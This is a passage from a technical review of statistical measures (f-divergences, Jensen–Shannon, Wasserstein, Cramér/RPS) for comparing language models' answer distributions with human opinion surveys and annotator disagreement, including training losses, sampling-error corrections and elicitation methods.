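| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | 0.450 | 0.200 | 1 |

An f-divergence is never negative. When every probability is positive, the average ratio is 1. Because f is convex, the average of f over the ratios is at least f(1), which is 0.

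Merging answers also never increases an f-divergence. If researchers combine the four newspaper answers into "trust" and "distrust", the group's distribution becomes (0.70, 0.30) and model A's becomes (0.95, 0.05). Total variation falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and JS from 0.170 to 0.085 bits, although the model is the same. A study that groups answers more coarsely will therefore tend to report better matches.

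When P and Q are close, the smooth members of the family are nearly proportional to one another. JS and squared Hellinger are then both about a quarter of the KL divergence in nats. This holds roughly for model U, where a quarter of the forward KL is 0.027 and JS is 0.028. The choice of measure matters mostly for models that are far from the group or that give an answer almost no probability.

### Pinsker's inequality and flattering scores

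KL figures are hard to interpret on their own. Pinsker's inequality translates them into percentage points, with KL in nats:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

If a model's forward KL is 0.02 nats, its probability for any answer, or any set of answers, differs from the group's share by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The inequality holds for both directions of KL, and the smaller one gives the tighter limit. For model A, the forward KL gives a limit of 0.54 and the reverse KL gives 0.47, while the true total variation is 0.45. Above 2 nats the inequality is uninformative, because total variation is never more than 1. A small total variation does not, in general, guarantee a small KL. A model that omits an answer held by 0.1% of the group can have a total variation distance of 0.001 and an infinite forward KL.

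Applying Pinsker's inequality to each KL term in JS shows that JS in nats is at least TV²/2. Corander, Remes and Koski, in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, derive upper and lower bounds on JS in terms of the squared total variation.

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, use a different bound to criticise a popular score. Researchers often report 1 − JS, in bits, so that higher is better. The paper proves that this score is never lower than the overlap between the distributions:

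Σ min(P(k), Q(k)) ≤ 1 − JS(P, Q)

The proof relies on a theorem of Lin's, and the urn game shows why it works. After seeing an answer, the best guesser is wrong with probability e, at most one half, and the remaining uncertainty about the source is at least 2e bits. The average error over all answers is half the overlap, and the average remaining uncertainty is 1 − JS. So 1 − JS is at least the overlap, which gives the inequality.

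The JS score can be much higher than the overlap. For an evenly split group and a model that answers (0.2, 0.8), the overlap is 0.70 but the JS score is 0.93. Model A has an overlap of only 0.55 with the newspaper group, yet its JS score is 0.83. This is less impressive than it looks, because the uniform model (model U), which uses no information about the group, scores 0.96. Using the JS distance instead removes much of this inflation, giving scores of 0.59 for model A and 0.80 for model U.

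The effect also appears in real results. Kurniawan and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a small, older language model, on a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model had learned only the majority verdicts. It picked the most common of the three verdicts for 50% of the test items, and its average overlap with the human distributions was 0.67, but its JS score was 0.85.

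The two scores usually rank models similarly. Kurniawan and colleagues found correlations between 0.92 and 0.98 on randomly generated distributions. To see which score agreed better with people, they asked 18 lawyers to compare pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied to a client's problem. The predictions came from models trained with 13 different methods. With RoBERTa, a multi-label version of the overlap score correlated at 0.80 with the lawyers' ranking of the methods, and the JS score at 0.67. With a larger Llama 3 model, the JS score did better, at 0.54 against 0.34, but neither of these correlations was statistically significant. One dataset and 13 methods are too little evidence to prefer either score. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both and emphasising overlap where readers need to understand the number. That is sensible because an overlap of 0.55 has a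 plain meaning, unlike a JS score of 0.83.

### JS as a training loss

A bounded measure is convenient for scoring a model, but the bound has a cost in training. The gradient of JS with respect to the model's logits is

∂JS(P, Q)/∂z_j = ½ Q_j [log(Q_j/M_j) − KL(Q‖M)]

As with reverse KL, the factor Q_j makes the gradient small for any answer the model rarely gives. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) derives the gradient for f-divergences in general and shows that forward KL's gradient vanishes only when the two distributions match, while the gradients of JS and reverse KL can approach zero even when the distributions are far apart.

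When a model is almost certain to answer "a great deal", its JS divergence from the newspaper group is about 0.396 bits, but all four JS gradients are close to zero, so training on JS barely changes the model. The forward-KL gradients are about (0.6, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1), so training on forward KL pushes the model strongly towards the three answers it almost never gives.

When a fifth of the group gives an answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001, the JS gradient is −0.0024, compared with −0.199 for forward KL and −0.0055 for reverse KL. Part of the difference is scale, since JS is about a quarter of KL near a match. Multiplying the JS gradient by four gives −0.0094, which is still 21 times smaller than the forward KL gradient. With two possible answers and a learning rate of 0.1, raising the neglected answer's probability to 0.1 takes about 3,000 steps under JS, compared with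 140 under forward KL. Quadrupling the learning rate for JS reduces its number of steps to about 740.

Strauss and colleagues tested this by distilling a teacher model into a student, using text the student had written. The task was to complete code using programming interfaces published after the student's release, so the student was unlikely to predict the right tokens. Reverse KL transferred the knowledge poorly, and so did JS, even though JS is a kind of compromise between forward and reverse KL. Forward KL succeeded, as did a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL. When the student was already fairly competent at a task, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better. If the same holds for opinions, JS is a poor loss for teaching a model views it almost never expresses, but may be adequate for adjusting the shares of views it already gives.

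### Training on one answer per person

Unlike cross-entropy, JS and total variation do not recover the group's shares from individual answers, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Suppose that 70% of a group answers yes and 30% answers no. Each person's answer counts as a distribution with probability 1 on their choice, and the loss is the average divergence between these distributions and the model's. If the model gives "yes" a probability q, the JS divergence (in nats) from a person who said yes is

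½[2 log 2 + q log q − (1 + q) log(1 + q)]

and its rate of change with q is ½ log[q/(1 + q)]. The expression for a person who said no has 1 − q in place of q. The average loss is therefore lowest where

0.7 log[q/(1 + q)] = 0.3 log[(1 − q)/(2 − q)]

The solution is q ≈ 0.82. The average loss there is 0.179 nats, compared with 0.185 for a model that matches the group exactly, so training would move that model away from the group. Total variation is worse because its average is lowest at q = 1. The distance from each person's answer is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer, so the average is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. Total variation is therefore the same flawed rule as scoring a model by the probability it gives to each answer, without taking the logarithm.

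The table shows the best model under each loss for this group and for one split 90/10.

| Loss averaged over single answers | 70/30 group | 90/10 group |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70/30 | 90/10 |
| JS | 82/18 | 99.8/0.2 |
| Squared Hellinger | 84/16 | 98.8/1.2 |
| Total variation | 100/0 | 100/0 |

With JS, a view that a tenth of the group holds would almost disappear from the model's answers.

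The reason is that a loss on single answers recovers the group's distribution only if it is a proper scoring rule. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general result that the strictly proper scoring rules are exactly the Bregman divergences, apart from an added constant. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function φ and measures how far φ at one point lies above its tangent at another:

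d(P, Q) = φ(P) − φ(Q) − ∇φ(Q)·(P − Q)

The terms of d(P, Q) that involve Q depend on P only linearly, through P − Q. If each person's answer is a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, the average of the lists is P. The average divergence over people is therefore d(P, Q) plus a term that does not depend on the model. With three or more possible answers, KL is the only f-divergence with this form, apart from a constant factor.

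JS works if developers tally the answers first and use the shares as the target, because it is zero only when the model's distribution matches those shares. Corander and colleagues prove that fitting a distribution by minimising its JS divergence from observed shares gives the right result as the sample grows, and that the method becomes equivalent to maximum likelihood, and so to minimising cross-entropy. But tallying requires several answers to the same question, and in the experiments of Kurniawan and colleagues JS generally performed worse than cross-entropy even with tallied targets.

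Sometimes the aim is to discard minority answers. In *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Englesson and Azizpour (2021) used JS on single labels to train image classifiers when some of the labels were wrong. They replaced the equal weights in JS with adjustable ones and proved that, after rescaling, the loss ranges from cross-entropy to total variation. Settings nearer total variation resist wrong labels better, but total variation is hard to optimise. An extended version, which also rewards consistent predictions for distorted copies of the same image, achieved the best results of its time on standard tests with wrong labels.

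The loss treats all minority responses in the same way, whether they are mistakes or real differences of opinion. A classifier should ignore the one person in ten who labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, but a model of a group should not ignore the one in ten who distrusts the local newspaper.

### How much a missing minority should cost

*Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) lists properties that a measure for comparing a model with divided annotators should have. It tests four measures against them on questions with two possible labels: cross-entropy, JS, Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance, which is twice total variation. According to the paper, the Manhattan and Euclidean distances have all the properties, JS lacks three and cross-entropy lacks most.

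Some of these verdicts need correcting. The paper defines the JS divergence but reports its square root, in nats. For a target of (0.9, 0.1), it lists "JSD" values of 0.1801 for the prediction (0.7, 0.3) and 0.1897 for (1, 0), while the divergences are 0.0324 and 0.0360. Taking the square root doesn't change the rankings. The paper also states that JS satisfies the triangle inequality, but only the square root does. In the paper's own example, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.117, which exceeds the sum of their divergences from the target, 0.068.

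Another property, "transitivity", requires that if a prediction q is closer to the target than r is, then q is also closer to r than the target is. The paper marks JS as failing and Manhattan as passing, but Manhattan fails too. If the target is (0.9, 0.1), the prediction (1, 0) is 0.2 from it and (0.7, 0.3) is 0.4 from it, but the two predictions are 0.6 apart. They lie on opposite sides of the target, so a measure can reasonably put them far apart.

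The complaints about cross-entropy are partly about its entropy term. A perfect prediction scores 0.693 for an evenly divided target but 0.325 for (0.9, 0.1), which Rizzi and colleagues call unfair. Forward KL leaves out that term and is zero in both cases. Predictions of exactly zero are a more serious problem. The paper gives the prediction (1, 0) a cross-entropy of 2.76 for the second target, although the true value is infinite. The reported value equals −0.1 log 10⁻¹², as if a probability of 10⁻¹² had replaced the zero. Using 10⁻⁶ instead would have halved the penalty, so its size depends on the replacement value.

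"Fair penalisation" requires a prediction with a smaller error in probability to get a better score. With the target (0.9, 0.1), the prediction (1, 0) is off by 0.1 and (0.7, 0.3) is off by 0.2. Manhattan distance scores the first better, but JS and cross-entropy score the second better, so those two fail the requirement. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the model is for. A pollster estimating the size of the minority is better off with an error of 10 points than one of 20. Someone who wants to hear the group's range of views may prefer a model that triples the minority's share to one that never expresses the minority's view.

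Each measure implies a relative weighting of these errors. The table shows what share the model would have to give the 10% minority before overstating it was as bad as leaving it out.

| Measure | Share as bad as zero |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 20% |
| Reverse KL | 26% |
| JS | 31% |
| Hellinger | 36% |
| Forward KL | none below 100% |

Requiring "fair penalisation" amounts to choosing the first row. That choice is defensible but not neutral, and a group with small minorities has reason to want a higher rate.

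The choice of measure affects competition rankings. Rizzi and colleagues re-scored the 2023 Learning With Disagreements contest, in which teams predicted how annotators split on matters such as hate speech. The contest had ranked teams by cross-entropy, and switching to Manhattan distance changed the rank of 79% of them, by an average of 2.1 places. Only 21% of the teams ranked differently under Manhattan and JS, with an average change of 0.4 places. The likely cause of the larger change is cross-entropy's heavy logarithmic penalty on predictions close to zero, which the bounded measures limit. The entropy term can't explain it, because that term is the same for every team on a given dataset.

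With more than two labels, Euclidean distance can favour the worse prediction. If the target is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7), a prediction spread evenly over the first four labels, which nobody chose, is closer in Euclidean distance than one that puts everything on the fifth. Total variation ranks the two correctly, with distances of 1 and 0.7, but neither measure depends on which labels are neighbours. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of the 2025 contest replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for unordered labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase ratings on a numerical scale, they chose the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when probability must move from 1 to 6 than from 1 to 2.

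## Measures for answers that have an order

An f-divergence adds up one term per answer, so reordering the answers doesn't change its value. This is a drawback when the answers have an order. Suppose that 70% of a group trusts the local newspaper "a great deal" and that each of the other three answers gets 10%. One model's distribution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and another's is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). Both have 30 percentage points less on "a great deal" than the group does, but the first has them on "a fair amount" and the second on "not at all". For both models, total variation is 0.30, forward KL is 0.253 nats and JS is 0.099 bits.

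Santurkar and colleagues rejected KL and total variation because these measures ignore the order of the answers. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", they rate a model that always answers "a fair amount" no better than one that always answers "not at all".

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, does distinguish the two models. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If neighbouring answers are one step apart, matching the group's distribution requires moving 0.3 of the first model's probability by one step and 0.3 of the second's by three steps, so their distances are 0.3 and 0.9.

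Finding the cheapest set of moves is easy on a line. Let F(k) be the cumulative share, meaning the share of answer k and all the answers before it. The net probability that has to cross the boundary between answers k and k + 1 is the gap between the two cumulative shares at that point. With K answers, the distance is the sum of the gaps:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k = 1 to K − 1

For the original newspaper group and the two models, the calculation is:

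| Answers up to and including | Group (P) | Model A | Gap | Model U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A fair amount | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Not much | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Sum | | | 0.79 | | 0.50 |

Dividing the distances by 3, the longest possible move in steps, gives 0.263 for A and 0.167 for U. Model A is still further from the group, but its Wasserstein distance is only 1.58 times that of U, while its total variation is 2.25 times as large. The gap is smaller because A misplaces more probability than U (45% against 20%) but by fewer steps on average (1.8 against 2.5).

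In this example, each distance equals the difference between the model's average answer and the group's, because each model's errors are all in the same direction. The two aren't equal in general. If half of a group chooses one end of the scale and half chooses the other, while a model splits its answers evenly between the two middle options, the averages are the same but the Wasserstein distance is 1.

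### The alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues turned the distance into a score that is 1 for a perfect match. For a set of questions, each with N possible answers, it is the average of

1 − W(P, Q)/(N − 1)

Model A scores 0.737 on the newspaper question and model U scores 0.833. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) call this score the standard metric in the field.

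Even bad models can get high scores. A model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.733, almost the same as A, although its total variation distance from the group is 0.70 and A's is 0.45. The worst possible model for this group, which always answers "not at all", still scores 0.333. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared the models with people. Each of their 60 demographic groups matched the US public better than any of the nine models did, and most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

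*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the score to the World Values Survey. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, at 0.862, which is less impressive given that a uniform guess gets 0.833 on the newspaper question. DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia's answers surprisingly well, and Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggested that it might have learned about the country indirectly from regional media.

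*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, offers a simpler explanation. Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions for a model that had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so a model that spreads its answers widely will match them even without any information about Mongolia. The researchers do not rule out real agreement, but a ranking of countries by this score partly reflects how divided each country is.

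### Why single answers give the wrong result

Training directly on the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account, fails when each target is one person's answer. If a person gives answer y, all of the model's probability has to move to y, so the loss is the average distance between the model's answers and y. Averaged over the group, each unit of probability on answer k adds to the loss the average distance from k to the group's answers. For the newspaper group, these average distances are 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 steps. The loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", which is the group's median.

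In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) analysed the bias for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose that 60% of a group says yes and the model gives "yes" a probability θ. The Wasserstein distance between the model's and the group's answers is |θ − 0.6|. Its gradient is −1 when θ is below 0.6 and +1 when θ is above, so training on it moves θ to 0.6. If each training target is instead one person's answer, the gradient is −1 when the person says yes and +1 when they say no. The average gradient is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for any θ, so training raises θ to 1.

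Tallying a few answers before calculating the loss helps only partly, because training then leads the model to the median of the sample shares, while the group's true share is their mean. With six answers per sample, the median share in this group is 4/6, so the model ends at 0.667 instead of 0.6. In a group where 90% say yes, 59% of five-person samples are unanimous, so the median is 1 and the model gives "no" zero probability. A 10% minority's answer gets zero probability unless each sample has at least seven answers, and a 1% minority's answer does unless each sample has at least 69.

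Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a given group and model, the sampled gradient converges to the true one as the sample grows, but that for any fixed sample size the gradient remains badly biased for some groups. A developer who uses the shares from a full survey as the target avoids this bias.

### The Cramér distance and the ranked probability score

Squaring the gaps between cumulative shares removes the bias. The result is the Cramér distance:

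C(P, Q) = Σ [F_P(k) − F_Q(k)]²

It is 0.273 for model A and 0.085 for model U. For the two models at the start of this section it is 0.09 and 0.27, so it also penalises the distant error three times as much. Bellemare and colleagues prove that if the gaps are raised to some power before they are added up, only the power 2 gives unbiased gradients. (Strictly, it is the square root of C that satisfies the triangle inequality.)

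When the target is one person's answer, forecasters call the same formula the ranked probability score, or RPS. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) traces it to work by Epstein and Murphy in 1969. It is strictly proper, and *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* (2020) explains why. Each boundary on the scale defines a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person trusts the newspaper at least a fair amount. The RPS adds up the Brier scores for these questions. Each Brier score is best on average when the predicted probability equals the true share, so the sum is best when all the predicted probabilities do.

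The table shows the average loss when each member of the newspaper group supplies one answer.

| Model | Wasserstein | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the group | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Model U | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The exact match ranks third under the Wasserstein loss and first under the ranked probability score (RPS). The average RPS is the Cramér distance plus 0.54, a constant that comes from disagreement within the group. Similarly, cross-entropy is forward KL plus the group's entropy.

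Bellemare and colleagues also compared the losses by training a network to predict a song's year of release, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 features of the recording. Training on the Cramér distance gave the smallest errors in the predicted year and the lowest Wasserstein loss, while training on the sampled Wasserstein loss did significantly worse. The Cramér-trained network had a slightly worse log loss than one trained on KL. They concluded that the Cramér distance is "strictly superior" to the Wasserstein distance for machine learning.

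That conclusion doesn't extend to KL. With a softmax, both order-sensitive losses, like JS, barely raise the probability of an answer that the model almost never gives. If a fifth of the group gives one answer to a yes-or-no question and the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.001, the gradient is −0.001 for the Wasserstein distance and −0.0004 for the Cramér distance, compared with −0.199 for forward KL. This may be one reason why Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, found that the Wasserstein loss did worse than KL in all five test settings, even though they trained on whole distributions.

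Some proposed improvements to the RPS lose its main advantage, which is that it is a proper score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the RPS implicitly favours symmetric predictions, and describes an alternative from Galdran's *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) that adds up the absolute gaps and then squares the total. This alternative is not proper. For a polarised group with shares (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), a model that matches the group averages 0.93 before rescaling, while a model that always gives the middle answer averages 0.80. Lower scores are better, so a developer who used this score would reward a model that fails to show the polarisation.

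### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest

Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the 2025 contest, dropped cross-entropy because Rizzi and colleagues had found that it gave counterintuitive results. Rizzi and colleagues had recommended Manhattan distance mainly for questions with two labels, but two of the four datasets in 2025 used rating scales. The organisers scored those two with the Wasserstein distance. In one, people rated the sarcasm of about 7,000 replies from 1 to 6. In the other, they rated from −5 to 5 how closely two questions paraphrased each other.

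They judged the new measures intuitive and robust, but noted that the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the dataset. The sarcasm scale is five steps long and the paraphrase scale is ten. The best team's distance was 0.746 for sarcasm and 0.983 for paraphrases. Dividing each distance by the length of its scale gives 0.149 and 0.098, which reverses the order and suggests that sarcasm was harder.

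The contest's use of Wasserstein distance rewarded teams for leaving out small minorities at the ends of the scale. The organisers don't discuss this problem, which follows from the analysis by Bellemare and colleagues. Between four and six people from a pool of 872 rated each sarcastic reply. Suppose that a tenth of the pool would give a certain reply a 6. A panel of four includes none of them 66% of the time, and a panel of six 53% of the time. With a panel of four, predicting 10% for the top rating adds an average of 0.13 to the Wasserstein distance, while moving that 10% down to a rating of 5 adds only 0.10. Manhattan distance has the same bias, but cross-entropy and the Cramér distance do not. The problem is less serious for paraphrases, because the same four people rated every pair and their own answers can be the target.

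### How far apart the answers are

Numbering the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 assumes that the steps between them are equal. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests how well models know cultural change, uses a formula that makes the step sizes explicit. It multiplies each cumulative gap by the distance between the two neighbouring answers, adds the results, and divides the total by the distance between the first and last answers.

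The distances assigned between answers can change which model is closer to the group. Suppose one model gives the newspaper group's answers as (0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10), which understates strong trust but gets the division between trust and distrust right. Another gives (0.40, 0.15, 0.35, 0.10), which moves 15% of the group from trust to distrust. With equal steps, the second model is closer, at 0.15 compared with 0.20. If the step from "a fair amount" to "not much" counts double, because it crosses from trust to distrust, the second model's distance rises to 0.30 and the first is closer. The ranking of models A and U is less sensitive to the choice of distances. If the first two steps are equal, the last would have to be almost six times as long as either of them before U was further away than A.

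Survey data rarely show how far apart adjacent answers should be, so it makes sense to check whether a result holds under other plausible spacings. It also matters whether the answers have an order at all. According to *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues treat every question in OpinionQA as ordered. The 2026 paper reports the Wasserstein distance, the JS distance and the average of the two. This average is hard to interpret because it combines a distance measured in steps along the answer scale with one that doesn't use the scale. *Reward Model Perspectives* instead uses the Wasserstein distance only for ordered answers.

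### "Neither", "refused" and "don't know"

Some answers don't fit on the scale or are listed out of order. One Pew question asks whether men or women in top business positions are better at working out compromises, and lists "no difference" last. Numbering the answers as listed would put "no difference" furthest from "men are better", so Santurkar and colleagues place a final hedging option at the mean of the others, which is 1.5 here. The N − 1 in their formula would then be 2, even though the answers are at most one step apart, so the score could never fall below 0.5. Dividing by the actual range, as *ChronoCulture* does, avoids this.

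They leave out "refused", rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compare refusal rates separately. The separate comparison is essential because a model that refused to answer 90% of the time, but otherwise divided its answers as the group does, would get a perfect alignment score. The problem was small in their tests because the models seldom refused.

"Don't know" is harder to handle. Placing it in the middle treats people without an opinion as moderates, and a model could replace them with real moderates while adding only half a step per person to the distance. Leaving it out discards information about how many people have no view. It can also be given its own distance from every other answer, since the Wasserstein distance works with any table of distances. The cumulative formula then no longer applies, so a computer has to search for the moves with the smallest total distance.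 On the newspaper scale, the distance from "don't know" to each other answer should be at least 1.5 steps. If it were 1, going from "a great deal" to "not at all" by way of "don't know" would take two steps instead of three, and the triangle inequality would fail.

The energy distance, which Bellemare and colleagues describe as an extension of the Cramér distance to several dimensions, also has unbiased gradients when a model is trained on single answers. To use it, a developer could place the four newspaper answers on a line and "don't know" off to one side. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) provides another option, strictly proper scores for answers linked in a network. The developer could link the four answers in a chain and decide which of them, if any, to link to "don't know".

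## Measuring the gap in practice

The measures described so far compare two known distributions, but researchers know neither exactly. They have answers from only a sample of the group, and the probabilities they get from a model depend on how they ask for them. Either problem can make the model seem closer to the group's judgements, or further from them, than it is.

### Sampling error in the target

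Suppose that n people, drawn at random from a group, answer a question with K possible answers. Let P̂(k) be the share of the sample that gives answer k, and let δ(k) = P̂(k) − P(k) be its error. Chance alone makes the sample diverge from its own group. *Two-dimensional Parallel Tempering for Constrained Optimization* (2025) includes a short derivation of the average size of this divergence. For small errors, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, so

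KL(P̂‖P) ≈ Σ δ(k) + ½ Σ δ(k)²/P(k)

The first sum is zero, because both sets of shares add up to 1. The average of δ(k)² is the variance of a sample share, P(k)[1 − P(k)]/n. Substituting it gives the expected divergence:

E[KL(P̂‖P)] ≈ (1/2n) Σ [1 − P(k)] = (K − 1)/(2n)

With four answers, this is 0.15 nats for ten people and 0.015 for a hundred. The approximation is slightly low for small samples, and the exact average for ten members of the newspaper group is 0.171. For the uniform model U, KL(U‖P) is only 0.122, so ten real members of the group are, on average, further from the group than a model that contains no information about it.

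Individual samples vary widely around the average. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) proves that 2n times the divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom as the sample grows. With four answers and 100 people, about one sample in 20 therefore has a divergence above 0.039.

This error carries over into a model's score. When researchers compare a model with a sample, the average forward KL is

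E[KL(P̂‖Q)] = KL(P‖Q) + E[KL(P̂‖P)]

Against panels of ten people, a model that matched the newspaper group perfectly would score 0.17 instead of zero, and model A would score 0.75 instead of 0.58. Averaging over thousands of questions does not remove this excess, because its average is positive on every question. The excess is the same for every model, so it does not favour one model over another.

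Subtracting (K − 1)/(2n), known as the Miller–Madow correction, removes most of the error. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) points out that this correction is crude because it depends on how many different answers occur, not on how evenly people divide among them. If 97% of a group gave one answer and 1% gave each of the other three, the exact average for ten people would be 0.072, less than half the figure for the newspaper group.

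The other direction, KL(P‖P̂), is infinite whenever the sample lacks an answer that somebody in the group would give. Researchers often avoid this by adding a small pseudo-count to every answer before calculating the shares. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), the average divergence is then about [(K₊ − 1)/2 + α₀]/n, where K₊ is the number of answers that the group uses and α₀ is the sum of the pseudo-counts on the answers that it doesn't use. If the group uses all four answers, the average is again 3/(2n). If it uses only two, adding 1 to every answer's count raises the average from 0.5/n to 2.5/n.

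For the newspaper group, the average total variation between a sample of the group and the whole group is about 0.20 for a sample of 10 people and 0.07 for 100. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. This sampling error raises the scores of good models more than those of bad ones. Against a sample of 100 people, a perfect model scores about 0.07 instead of zero, while model A still scores about 0.45, because chance errors seldom reverse the direction of its large gaps from the group. With a small panel, the best models therefore score closer to the rest than they should.

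For weighted surveys, n should be the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same margin of error. It is smaller than the number of respondents. For the 252 youngest adults in the Pew survey of August 2026, it is about 171.

### Split halves and the noise floor

Researchers can also measure sampling error directly by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and calculating the divergence between the halves. The result is a noise floor, the divergence to expect between two samples of the same group. This method is most useful where the formula is unreliable, as with panels of three or four judges.

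*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) compares the distribution of human labels with the votes of three language models. Trained student assistants labelled 2,184 passages about migrants using ten categories, such as solidarity based on need or opposition based on economic cost. The comparison covers only passages with at least three annotators.

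| Comparison with human labels | JS | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Other human annotators (ten random splits) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Three models voting | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Single models | 0.48–0.50 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Model labels shuffled between passages | 0.69 | 0.75 |

A JS of 0.39 is only slightly higher than the figure for people compared with one another, so it is a better result than it would seem on its own. The three models together cover 88% of the distance from the shuffled baseline to the human figure.

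That percentage makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because half a panel is noisier than the whole. With four annotators, the human comparison is between two votes and the other two, while the model comparison is between three model votes and all four human votes. The expected squared error is proportional to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the human comparison and 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58 for the model comparison. Three models that voted exactly as people do should therefore score below 0.35.

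A score close to the floor can also hide a systematic error. The models chose "none", meaning neither solidarity nor opposition, more often than people did. Random disagreements tend to cancel out when researchers add up labels across many passages, but this bias doesn't. When Kostikova and colleagues calculated the share of "none" in each decade from the models' votes, the typical error was 12 percentage points. A statistical correction that used human labels for about a fifth of the passages reduced it to 4 points.

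### Getting a distribution out of a model

Researchers can obtain a model's output distribution in several ways. They can read the token probabilities of the answer labels, which involves no sampling error but requires access to those probabilities. They can also ask the question many times and count the answers, so the formula for sampling error applies to the model too. Alternatively, they can ask the model to write a sequence of simulated answers in a single reply or to state the percentages directly.

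Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed how much the choice can matter. They used 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to answer as a group, such as Democrats or the people of a country. In one condition the prompt only named the group, and in another it also gave the group's real answer shares for five similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over both conditions. The models are all long out of date.

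| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

A uniform guess scored 0.363, so on the same questions GPT-4 did much worse than a uniform guess when measured by its token probabilities and much better when measured by its stated percentages. Much of the error in the token probabilities was overconfidence, since rescaling the temperature reduced GPT-4's token-probability score to 0.273. In a simpler test, the researchers told the models the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds they were given, while their written sequences and stated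 percentages were much closer.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap, defined as the percentage by which the error of the written sequence exceeds that of the stated percentages. It was 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude Opus. However, 30 answers cannot reproduce a distribution exactly. Even 30 random draws from the true human shares had an average total variation of 0.115. If this error is independent of a model's other errors, drawing 30 answers from GPT-4's stated percentages would raise its score from 0.229 to roughly 0.26. On that assumption, sampling noise may account for about half of GPT-4's gap and less than a third of Claude Opus's. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap, 9%, but only because its stated percentages were poor too.

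The researchers also asked people to guess the groups' answers to the American questions. The guesses had an average total variation of 0.250 from the actual answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. Meister and colleagues did not find GPT-4's lower figure reassuring, since people are known to be bad at predicting their political opponents' opinions, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

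Stated percentages can match human labels less closely than repeated sampling or token probabilities do. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were abusive or offensive, using 101 items from each of three datasets. On a dataset of tweets about Brexit, the stated percentages had an average total variation of 0.36 from the human labels, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for the other two methods. The ranking was the same on the other two datasets. The likely reason is that the human annotators were unanimous on many items, 69% in the Brexit dataset and 86% in another. A confident answer is right for such items, but stated percentages tend to be less extreme. Most items had only two to six annotators, so some of the unanimity was probably due to chance.

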